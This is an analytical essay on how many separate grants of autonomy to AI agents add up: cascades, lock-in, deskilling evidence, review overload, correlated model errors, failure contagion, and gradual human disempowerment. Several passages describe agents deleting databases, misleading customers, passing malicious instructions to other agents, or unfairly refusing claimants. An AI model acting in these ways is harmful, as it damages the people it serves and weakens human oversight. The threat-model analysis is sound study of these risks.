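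*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the extreme example of 100 people who would each act as soon as one other person did, but who all do nothing because nobody is willing to start. Macy and Evtushenko also found that the large effect of a single missing threshold largely depends on Granovetter's assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. In their simulations, people sometimes act too early or fail to act when their threshold has been reached. In one version this happens about 3% of the time on average, which is enough to carry most cascades past a small gap. Random early starts can also set off a cascade that otherwise wouldn't begin, and both effects are stronger in larger groups.

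Among millions of users, then, one cautious firm is very unlikely to decide the outcome. Macy and Evtushenko still agree with Granovetter's main point, that a cascade can stop at a level that doesn't match what people want. The model also fits some grants of autonomy better than others. A programmer who clicks "don't ask again" because the prompts are tedious isn't waiting to see how many other programmers have done so. Firms competing for the same customers probably do watch one another.

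### Lock-in and the choice between checking and delegating

A cascade could produce a high level of delegation that is hard to reverse. Lock-in is a state that persists because anyone who leaves it on their own ends up worse off, even if everyone would prefer a different state. The economist Brian Arthur described how this happens with technologies. Once a product is widely used, new users may be better off choosing it over a superior rival, because people already know how to use it, it works with what others have, and mass production makes it cheap.

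Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, extends Arthur's account to the use of AI. The paper sorts users' habits into five strategies, which run roughly from the most human effort to the least:

- Reflective augmentation: the user treats an AI answer as something to argue with, and adopts its conclusions only after working through the reasons independently.
- Collaborative synthesis: the user sets the goals and develops the result with the AI over several rounds.
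- Supervisory verification: the AI produces the work, and the user checks it explicitly before using it.
- Selective offloading: the user checks closely when an error would be costly and delegates when it wouldn't.
- Instrumental delegation: the user accepts the AI's output by default, unless an error is obvious.

Users change strategies as their trust changes, as they notice errors, and as checking takes more or less effort. Hila expects those who mainly want to understand a subject to delegate more as their trust grows, then pull back when they find mistakes. Those who mainly want to produce a lot are likely to settle into instrumental delegation, because they are less likely to notice errors in fluent, confident answers, and noticing them might have changed their minds.

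Hila then treats the choice between checking and delegating as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish, but both do worse if both are selfish than if neither is. The paper gives only the order of the payoffs, so the numbers here are illustrative. If two people both check their AI's work, each gets 3, and if both delegate without checking, each gets 1. If only one checks, the one who delegates gets 5, because they save time and still benefit from the other's reliable work, and the one who checks gets 0. Whatever the other person does, each does better by delegating, so both delegate and get 1 instead of 3. Across a society, the shared benefit is a reliable stock of information and products, which people can enjoy without doing any of the checking.

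For lock-in, Hila modifies Arthur's formula for what a choice is worth to each person who makes it:

U(n) = P(n)/C + r·n

Here n is the number of people who delegate, P(n) is the quality of the results, C is the effort delegating takes, and r is what each person gains from every other person who works the same way. In Hila's version, quality falls as n grows because undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to judge the output, a decline that Arthur's version doesn't include. Hila's text allows quality to rise at first and fall only past some critical number of users, but the condition stated for the formula is that quality always falls.

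An invented example shows how people can get stuck with a worse outcome. Each of 100 people either delegates or checks carefully. Each choice is worth its quality divided by its effort, plus 0.05 (r) for each person who makes it. Careful checking has a steady quality of 12 and takes an effort of 2. Delegating takes an effort of 1, and its quality starts at 10 and falls by 0.06 with each person who delegates. If everyone checks, each gets 11, and a lone delegator would get about 10, so nobody has a reason to start. If everyone delegates, quality falls to 4 and each gets 9, but someone who returned to checking alone would get only about 6.

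Delegators do better by going back to checking if fewer than 25 people delegate, and people who check do better by delegating if more than 25 do. The group can therefore settle with everyone checking and getting 11 each, or with everyone delegating and getting 9 each, and a fairly small number of early choices may decide which. Once everyone delegates, more than 75 people would have to return to checking together before any of them did better by it.

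Hila describes three states a society might settle into. In "delegation lock-in", people who would rather check their AI's work stop because checking leaves them behind everyone else. This state may not last, since errors could multiply until nobody can tell good work from bad. In "stratified assurance", a lasting minority of careful users keeps delegation from taking over completely. In "high-integrity provenance", organizations impose rules on things like disclosure and auditing that change individuals' incentives.

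The surveys of programmers look most like stratified assurance, since some developers closely supervise their agents even for routine testing. But a society moving toward lock-in would look the same partway there. Hila doesn't estimate which state is most likely, and the paper contains no data. Its payoffs are assumptions. The most important one, that everyone would be better off if everyone checked, depends on people being good at checking. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the human testers did far worse than the automated classifier, so universal human checking would probably be the worse outcome for that task.

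### Lock-in without harm to others

Lock-in can also arise within one person. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a learner whose skill, measured from 0 to 1, and share of tasks handed to AI both change over time. Skill grows when the learner does a task and decays when the learner hands it over. The learner delegates more whenever the AI does better than the learner would alone, and less whenever it does worse.

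If the share of delegated tasks never changed, skill would settle at a single level wherever it began. With one set of values from Huang and Vishnoi's illustrations, someone who always delegates a third of tasks ends up with a skill of 0.5. If the share instead responds to results, the learner ends up with either full skill and no delegation or no skill and total delegation. For example, if the AI has a skill of 0.5 and the learner starts at the same level, skill climbs to the maximum when the learner begins by delegating slightly less than a third of tasks, but falls to zero when the learner begins with slightly more. Better AI widens the range of starting points that end in lost skill, and it also makes delegation look beneficial for longer.

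Huang and Vishnoi chose their equations to make the analysis tractable and didn't fit them to data, and real people don't end up with perfect skill or none. They did find the same split into two outcomes when they varied the equations. Unlike in the commons model, nobody in their model harms anyone else. Learners judge AI by today's results and don't count the skill they are losing. A whole society could therefore become dependent on AI without any externality, because many people made the same mistake about themselves. Charging people for harm to others wouldn't prevent this, but better information might.

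### Do these models fit AI delegation?

The commons model applies only when most of the harm falls on others, but firms bear much of the harm from bad delegation. An agent that deletes a live database has usually deleted its own user's data. A shop whose agent misleads customers may lose them, and may also have to compensate them. Firms buy products with automated safeguards largely to protect themselves from such accidents.

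In the example of the 1,000 firms, the gain of 5 can be what is left after a firm has paid for its own accidents, so those costs don't remove the problem by themselves. The result depends on how much of the remaining harm each firm has to pay for. The kth firm to delegate adds about k/50 to the total harm. If it had to pay for all of that, firms would stop delegating at 250, the best total. If it had to pay for half, they would stop at 500, so imperfect liability can still reduce delegation. If it had to pay for a quarter or less, all 1,000 would still delegate, and liability would have no effect.

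Liability also works better for harms that can be traced to one firm. A court can identify the firm whose agent made a wrong payment, but it would struggle to say which of a thousand firms had made a market fragile or caused a profession to lose a skill. Firms are therefore least likely to pay for harms that come from many decisions at once, and the argument that sensible separate choices can produce a bad total relies mainly on those harms.

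Because developers set the defaults, the number of people deciding may be much smaller than the number of users. A developer whose product causes widespread damage can lose customers everywhere, so it probably bears a larger share of the harm than any one user does. Olson's argument gives some reason to expect more restraint from a handful of developers than from millions of users. But developers also have more to gain from delegation because they earn money from it.

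The political scientist Elinor Ostrom also challenged the model by studying how people manage shared resources in practice. Hardin thought that shared resources needed either private ownership or coercion that most of the people affected had agreed to. Ostrom and her colleagues found many communities that had avoided ruin by making their own rules. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers whose records they compared, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where. Of 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well. Ostrom objected to treating the users of a shared resource like the prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma, because users such as fishers can talk to one another, while the police keep the prisoners apart.

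Ostrom's work also supports Hardin in some settings. People tend to overuse a shared resource when they don't know each other and can't effectively communicate or reach agreements. In laboratory experiments, anonymous participants took too much, and letting them talk reduced the overuse. Most people who grant autonomy to AI agents are more like the anonymous participants than the fishers. They don't know who else is granting autonomy or how much, and those who suffer the consequences may live in another country. Firms in one industry are better placed to coordinate, since they often know their rivals and may meet them in trade associations.

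AI agents may themselves use shared resources on behalf of different people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents that each sensibly pursue their own task could exhaust something they all need, such as a shared allowance for an online service. Agents that see others taking too much may take more themselves. The paper also accepts that a shared resource need not collapse where somebody monitors use and enforces limits. *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) asks whether agents would organize themselves as the communities Ostrom studied did. The agents it considers can hand decisions to a central agent to save costs, and can leave if they detect that it is exploiting them.

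*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on a commons problem in which a group had to reach a common target or risk a loss. Groups succeeded significantly more often when members chose or programmed an agent to play for them, probably because people who commit to a strategy in advance don't react angrily when others contribute too little. Yet most participants said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves, perhaps because the gains were very unequal. If they had been free to follow that preference, the groups might have delegated too little.

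In other, less encouraging experiments in the review, people cooperated less with machines than with other people and were keen to exploit machines they expected to cooperate. They were also more likely to cheat when an agent did it for them, particularly if they could avoid asking for it explicitly. Many of the agents were simple programs with fixed rules, playing games for small stakes, so the findings may not carry over to firms that use modern AI agents. But the review's mixed results do count against the assumption that more delegation always means more selfish behaviour.

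### A commons problem, a coordination problem or no problem

To tell which model applies, it helps to ask what a firm would do if all the others stopped delegating, and whether it would want them to stop.

In a commons problem, each firm would like every firm to stop delegating, or at least cut back, but would itself continue. The 1,000 firms are in this position, as are the firms Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe. A public promise to hold back does little to help, because every firm gains by breaking it.

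In a coordination problem, the firm would stop if the others did. The 100 people caught in lock-in would each do better if they all returned to checking, and nobody would then gain by delegating again, so a shared standard or an agreed date might be enough without penalties. Hila's paper describes such a case alongside its prisoner's dilemma. Members of a small team do best if they all disclose their use of AI and record their sources, but each would rather match the others than be the only one who does. It is stable for everyone to do this or for nobody to, and a conversation could move the team from the second outcome to the first.

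If the firm would carry on and prefers that the others do too, there is no problem to solve. This holds in the example with a quarter of the harm, and it reasonably describes much everyday delegation, such as letting an agent run tests on a firm's own code. The total could even be too low, because delegation may benefit people who take no part in the decision, for instance by making expert advice cheaper. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe their model as the mirror image of older "big push" models in economics, in which no firm invests because investing alone is unprofitable, although all would gain if they invested together.

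A single firm may face all of these situations at once. It can let agents test its code without hurting anyone. It may be willing to label AI-written reports if its competitors do too. And it may stop hiring the junior staff who would have learned to check an agent's work, while hoping that other firms keep training them.

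## What shared resources does widespread delegation use up?

For the commons argument to hold, each grant of autonomy must use up a little of something many people rely on, as each grazing animal uses up some of the grass on Hardin's pasture. Three plausible candidates are the supply of people who can check AI and take over from it, the time people have for reviewing, and the independence of failures, which means that one AI system can fail without others failing at the same time. Researchers have mostly studied these in single professions, firms or sets of models. Their work does more to explain how each resource could run down than to show how much is left.

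### People who can check AI and take over from it

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI tools can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

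Four centres in Poland introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. It was on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared unaided examinations from roughly three months before the tool's introduction with those from three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

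The fall remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but AI may not have caused all of it. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did almost twice as many examinations in the second period. Doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier. Even with the AI on, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. They may have become worse at the whole task, or something unrelated to AI may have made adenomas harder to find. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination hardly changed, though these were too rare for a small change to show.

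A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The trial measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%, which was not significantly different from the starting rate. Some of these less experienced doctors did only a few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

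Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. A skill that comes back with practice is hard to use up permanently. But if an AI system failed without warning, doctors would be in the Polish doctors' position, with no time to regain their skill. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

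All these doctors had learned to do colonoscopies before they used AI. People who learn with AI from the start may never acquire the skill at all. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* by randomly assigning 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to check an AI's work. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks.

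Quiz scores varied with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. In three of them, people kept thinking about the problem, for example by asking for explanations, and average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, people relied on the AI to write or fix the code, and average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. The groups were small, and because people chose how to use the AI, the stronger programmers may have been the ones who asked for explanations.

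*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews other experiments, which had mixed results. In one, with 211 participants, access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. The gains were mostly among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In a set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help improved people's immediate performance but lowered their later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. Using AI doesn't always reduce people's skills, but handing the thinking over to it often seems to.

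A loss of skill can be hard to see while people still have AI help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. Those who asked may have been weaker to begin with. But they did better with AI than they could alone, so a manager who saw only the assisted work would probably overrate their skill.

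Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" by wearing down the skills that supervising AI agents requires. They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point about industrial automation, that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared for the rare emergencies the system can't handle. Someone who supervises an agent approves a long stream of steps without doing any of them, loses track of the work, and falls back on rules of thumb such as trusting a fluent explanation.

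Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop through which one person's carelessness could affect others. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by whether users approve of their work. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour easily skimmed plans over correct ones. All of that developer's customers would then have agents that are harder to check. Mitchell and colleagues raise this possibility in a position paper and don't measure it. Much of the evidence they cite concerns chatbots or older kinds of automation, or relies on people's own reports.

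### When lost skill is a social cost

Losing a skill is a private matter if it harms only the person who loses it. Someone who lets AI write all their birthday messages may regret it later, but strangers are no worse off. The loss becomes a social problem when other people were relying on the skill.

One shared resource is the pool of trained workers. A firm that teaches a junior programmer to review code pays for the teaching, but any other firm can then hire the programmer. If AI can do the junior work, each firm saves money by not training anyone, and all of them later recruit from a smaller pool.

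Skilled people also form a reserve for emergencies. Suppose a region has ten hospitals, each with five doctors who can read scans unaided, and would need 12 such doctors to get through a failure of its AI systems. Each hospital saves money by letting the skill lapse. After seven have done so, 15 of these doctors remain, which is still enough. When the eighth does, ten remain, and in a failure some patients would wait too long. None of the hospitals meant to use up the reserve, and the first seven did no noticeable harm. The reserve matters most when many systems fail at once, because a hospital whose system failed alone could borrow doctors from its neighbours.

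An obvious objection is that calculators seem to have done society no harm, even though most people can no longer do long division quickly by hand. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno list the calculator with writing, print and the search engine as tools that changed how people think, and few people would want to give any of them up.

But calculators are nearly always right, so people don't need much skill to catch their mistakes. They also break one at a time, and someone with a broken one can borrow another. An agent chooses its own steps, and it may take an expert to notice a bad one. Mitchell and colleagues give a similar answer to the claim that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorize as it works.

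This answer is less convincing where AI is also better than people at checking. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the classifier caught far more than the human testers did, so there is little point in preserving people's skill at that check. As AI becomes more reliable, more tasks will resemble arithmetic. The ability to take over when AI fails would still be useful, and firms can maintain it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest regular work without AI, rotation between assisted and unassisted tasks, and planted errors that test whether supervisors are paying attention. All of these cost money, and a firm has little reason to pay for the part of the benefit that goes to others.

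Studies provide fairly good evidence that people who hand over a task learn less about it, at least over hours or days. It is reasonable to infer that delegation is using up society's supply of skilled people, but none of these studies tested this directly. They didn't measure how many members of a profession can still work unaided, or whether that number is falling.

### Time for reviewing

An hour spent checking one piece of AI work can't be spent checking another, so more delegation could leave too little time for review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within twelve months. The company measured output by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues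 normally review before it goes in. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

Output did double, though it took ten months. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. Review changed as follows:

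| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Individual reviewers seem to have had no additional careful attention to give.

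Yet the code didn't become visibly worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, often a sign that something had gone wrong, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix for the same project than a new feature. If more delegation simply exhausted the capacity to review, at least one of these figures should have worsened as the load doubled and a smaller share of changes got a commented review. Instead, the company filled the gap partly with more human review but mostly with automated review, which can grow as fast as the code does. This evidence, from more than two years at a real firm, counts against depletion.

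This doesn't settle the question, though, because measures of reversals and quick fixes can miss slow damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times while all pull requests grew 1.8 times, but it's unclear from the data whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. The company also had many new projects and didn't limit its spending on AI tools, so other firms may find the change harder.

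Review also teaches people how a program works, so less review could leave fewer people able to take over from the AI. Reviewers regain their time quickly when their workload falls, but rebuilding an understanding of a large program takes much longer. The measures used by He and colleagues would not have detected a loss of understanding.

Reviewing time is more like a commons when the people submitting work don't pay the reviewers. This is true of volunteers who maintain free software and of journals and archives, some of which now limit how many papers an author may submit. Some research has found that the extra output from AI-assisted programming left more of the maintenance work to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. Within a single company, reviewing time isn't really a commons, because the same employer pays the people who write the code and the people who review it. The employer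 bears the cost of overloading reviewers and can hire more of them or buy more automated review. A long study of volunteer projects would therefore test depletion better than a study of one well-funded firm.

### Whether different AI systems fail independently

When failures are independent, people who suffer one can usually get help from people who don't. Suppose 100 firms each use an AI system that fails on 5% of days. If the failures are independent, about five firms are in trouble on a typical day, and the other 95 can serve the failed firms' customers. If all the firms use the same system and it fails for everyone at once, no firm fails on 95% of days, but all 100 fail on the other 5%. The average is five failures a day in both cases, but in the second case no firm is left to help. A firm that switches to the most popular system may well be choosing the best one, but it also uses up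 a little of the variety that protected the others.

Buying AI models from different suppliers restores only some independence, because the models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, on questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs. Competition to build better models may therefore be making their mistakes more alike, though better models also make fewer mistakes.

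Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1% would get no interview. When each firm used a language model chosen at random from a varied set, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably poor candidates whom any sensible ranking would reject, so the 20% figure overstates the harm. But an applicant whom the models misjudge in the same way is far less likely to get an interview at another firm.

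Agreement on mistakes was even higher in a test of legal knowledge, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026). Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Asking more models is of little use when most of them share the same misconception. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

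Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means moving together perfectly. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research that used different questions.

Some of these comparisons probably make the models look more alike than they are. Multiple-choice tests include tempting wrong answers, which attract humans too, so random choice is a low baseline. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, applied a stricter one to 38 models and ten sets of questions. They calculated how much shared failure to expect from each model's error rate and from how often other models converged on the same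 wrong answer. They then scored the excess on a scale from 0 (no more than expected) to 1 (the maximum possible). Groups of model pairs averaged about 0.09 to 0.17, a modest excess.

The correction makes sense for finding out whether two particular models are unusually alike. But it removes too much for judging the risk to society, because it treats wrong answers that nearly every model tends to give as part of the normal background, and those mistakes would affect the most firms at once.

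Tieman and Markou also found that some pairs of models protect against each other's errors better than others. They measured the similarity of two models' writing by how well a compression program could shrink their answers together, after adjusting for the characters each model used. The least similar pairs had about half as much excess shared failure as the most similar pairs. A firm that wants one model to check another could therefore look for a dissimilar pair, but it has no reason to consider how its choice benefits other firms.

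Nearly all the evidence that AI models share errors comes from test questions, where it is strong. There is much less evidence about how often shared errors make many firms fail together in practice.

### How one agent's failure spreads to others

Failures can also coincide because one causes the next. An agent that has gone wrong might send a false order or a malicious instruction to other agents, which then act on it. The branching ratio is the average number of further agents that one failing agent takes down. At a ratio of 0.8, one failure causes 0.8 more on average, those cause 0.64, and so on. The average total, including the first failure, is

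1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5

At a ratio of 0.95, the same formula gives 20. Above 1, each round of failures is on average larger than the one before, so a failure may spread until few agents are left for it to reach, though some failures would still die out early by chance.

Wider permissions at one firm can raise this ratio for everyone. Suppose ten firms run equal numbers of agents, a failing agent takes down 0.8 others on average, and the damage falls evenly across all ten firms. One firm then lets its agents place orders and change shared files without approval, so that each of its failing agents now takes down 1.6 others. The average ratio rises to 0.88 and the average failure grows from 5 agents to 8.3. Nine tenths of the additional failures happen at the other firms, which changed nothing. If more firms do the same, the damage grows much faster:

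| Firms with wider permissions | Average branching ratio | Agents lost per failure, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 25 |
| 3 | 1.04 | No limit |

The third firm does what the first one did, probably for equally good reasons, but it pushes the system past the point after which failures no longer tend to die out. It might not know this, because whether the system crosses that point also depends on permissions that other firms have granted.

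Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, develop a much more detailed theory of this kind. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, though the views in the paper are their own. In their models, contagion between agents has a critical threshold, and firms invest too little in prevention because part of the benefit goes to others. This shortfall grows the further a failure can spread. Dividing the network into segments slows contagion, but cutting the technical links may not be enough, because a compromised agent may also persuade others through ordinary messages.

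When many firms' agents run on the same model, one fault in it can affect them all, even without contagion. Adding more agents doesn't reduce this risk. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring can't eliminate the risk of irreversible system-wide harm, and that reducing it requires limiting shared dependence in advance. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that review can't intercept an irreversible action, which seems too strong where an automated check runs before the action, as in Claude Code. Their figures are illustrative, and they describe fitting their models to real data as the main open problem.

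The evidence for cascades among agents is therefore mostly theoretical, and none of these papers measures the branching ratio of agents in real use. It also matters who governs the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes systems in which one organization governs every agent from shared environments with agreed rules and from open environments with no central authority. An organization that governs every agent bears most of the harm from a cascade and can restrict the agents' permissions, but it can't do that for agents that belong to others. Agents are only beginning to deal with one another across organizations.

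The ratio between firms is therefore probably low today, but there is little warning of trouble at low ratios. Raising the ratio from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the average size of a failure only from 2 agents to 2.5, while the same increase from 0.85 to 0.95 raises the average from 6.7 agents to 20.

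## Could a high total lead to gradual disempowerment?

Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could lose much of their influence over society through AI even if no AI agent fails. It is probably the most serious harm anyone has linked to a high level of aggregate delegation. It is plausible that, in the early stages, employers and governments would come to need people less and so have less reason to serve them. It is much less certain that the loss would become permanent, or that it would reach everyone instead of leaving a small group of owners and officials in charge.

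### Why economies and governments have served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) gave the idea its name and its fullest defence in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They start from the view that economies, cultures and states broadly, though never completely, give people what they want. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting, striking, and choosing what to buy and where to work. But Kulveit and colleagues attribute most of it to a less visible fact, that no large system has ever been able to run without human labour and thought.

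A business needs workers and customers with wages to spend. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has reason to educate them and to avoid provoking them too far. Even a dictator needs police who will obey. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with them. As a hint of what happens when institutions need people less, Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue and can be less attentive to citizens than governments that depend on taxes.

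AI could weaken the influence people exert deliberately as well as the influence they have because they are needed. A strike works because the employer loses output. If AI agents can do the strikers' work, workers keep the right to strike, but striking loses most of its effect. If politicians rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws, and explain existing law, voters still choose the politicians, but the politicians decide less. AI may also be better than people at doing harmful things that an economy already rewards, such as making videos that people find hard to stop watching.

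Other researchers had described parts of this earlier. Paul Christiano warned in 2019 that machine learning would make society better at getting what it can measure, which could cause a slow-rolling catastrophe. The closest to the argument about aggregate delegation is the "production web" described by Critch and Russell (2023). In this scenario, companies automate their operations to work faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals close sooner. People can't agree on when to slow this down. Eventually the companies no longer need humans as workers or customers, and have no commercial reason to protect them.

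### What pushes firms and governments to delegate

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures on firms. A firm falls behind its competitors if its managers insist on reviewing decisions that a rival's agents make in seconds. AI also scales more easily than human labour, since training a human expert takes years and copying a model takes only computing power. Employing people means minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, which have few equivalents for AI. Finally, workers and employers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, so human labour can become a worse option even before AI outperforms it.

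Governments have similar reasons to delegate. They fear falling behind other countries, they want cheaper administration, and AI officials don't take bribes or build a power base.

These pressures are real, but it is unclear how strong they are, since the firms Armstrong and Shah studied still had considerable choice. Falling investment in human skill may well take effect first, because it depends only on what people expect AI to do.

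### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. Suppose people direct 80 billion of the 100 billion spent in an economy each year, and AI systems direct the rest. Later, people direct 100 billion out of 1,000 billion. They direct more money than before, but their share has fallen from 80% to 10%.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. This can happen in the same example if AI-run businesses bid for the same land and electricity until the things people buy cost twice as much. The 100 billion then buys only what 50 billion used to, and people are worse off than when they started.

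Kulveit and colleagues also apply the distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment to culture and the state. They compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways more vibrant than ever while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. In the relative version for government, elections would continue, crime might fall and services might improve, but citizens would have less and less effect on decisions. In the absolute version, people would live under laws they couldn't understand, enforced by a state that had little need of them.

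### How losing influence in one place affects the others

Firms, governments and individuals all have their own reasons to use more AI, so none of them can be relied on to check the others. If firms stop needing workers, a government could tax the firms and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this shifts the burden to the state. Citizens would depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them for its revenue. They also point out that one part of society can influence others in harmful ways, as when tobacco companies spent money for decades to sway policy and public attitudes.

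The same connections could also help people. Most states still need their citizens, and a state that answers to voters can restrain firms that have stopped needing workers. Kulveit and colleagues show that such help isn't guaranteed, but they don't show that harm would spread faster than correction. Timing probably matters a great deal, because citizens can bargain for a share of AI profits from a much stronger position while their government still needs their taxes.

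### What aggregate delegation adds to the argument

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the path to disempowerment into three steps: people transfer important authority to AI, their influence declines, and they lose any realistic means of getting it back. They stress that each step needs its own argument, because people can delegate a great deal and still keep the ability to change the arrangement. Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, warns that key decisions across global society could pass from humans to machines, but this warning covers only the first step.

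Aggregate delegation explains the transfer of authority best, because it shows how authority could move on a large scale without anyone proposing it. It also helps explain why people lose influence. If one firm replaces its accountants with AI agents, the accountants can look for work at other firms, which still have to offer terms that attract them. If every firm does so, the accountants have no bargaining power left.

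But the size of the total doesn't determine how much influence people lose. Agents could run billions of software tests without review, and voters, workers and customers would have as much influence over society as before. People could also lose influence while AI has hardly any independence. A government that used police drones under strict control, with an officer approving every action, would still need far fewer officers, so there would be fewer people who might refuse an order. In Kulveit and colleagues' argument, people are protected because institutions need them, and having a person approve each action doesn't preserve that need.

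The most important quantity is therefore how much institutions would lose by doing without people. AI's independence and people's dependence on AI both affect this, but neither is the same thing.

### When could a benefits agency no longer go back?

Suppose a public agency has 960 caseworkers who decide 480,000 benefit claims a year. It first has an AI agent draft decisions for caseworkers to sign. The drafts are good, so the agency lets the AI decide simple claims alone, and later nearly all claims. Each step makes payments faster and cheaper to process, and most claimants are pleased.

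A new government then wants people to decide claims again, perhaps because the agent has been refusing some group unfairly. Suppose an experienced caseworker can train one recruit a year, so the number of caseworkers can at most double each year. The rules may also have become harder for people to apply, since an agent can apply complicated rules as easily as simple ones and lawmakers have had no reason to keep them simple. If a claim now takes a person four times as long, the agency needs 3,840 caseworkers instead of 960.

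| Caseworkers left | Years to rebuild under the old rules | Years to rebuild under the harder rules |
|---|---|---|
| 480 | 1 | 3 |
| 240 | 2 | 4 |
| 120 | 3 | 5 |
| 30 | 5 | 7 |

A government with a four-year term is unlikely to start a project that takes longer than that, because it would pay the costs and its successor could cancel it. Going back to human caseworkers therefore becomes unrealistic when fewer than 60 are left under the old rules, or fewer than 240 under the harder rules. At 240, the agency still employs a quarter of its original staff and probably looks quite capable of taking the work back.

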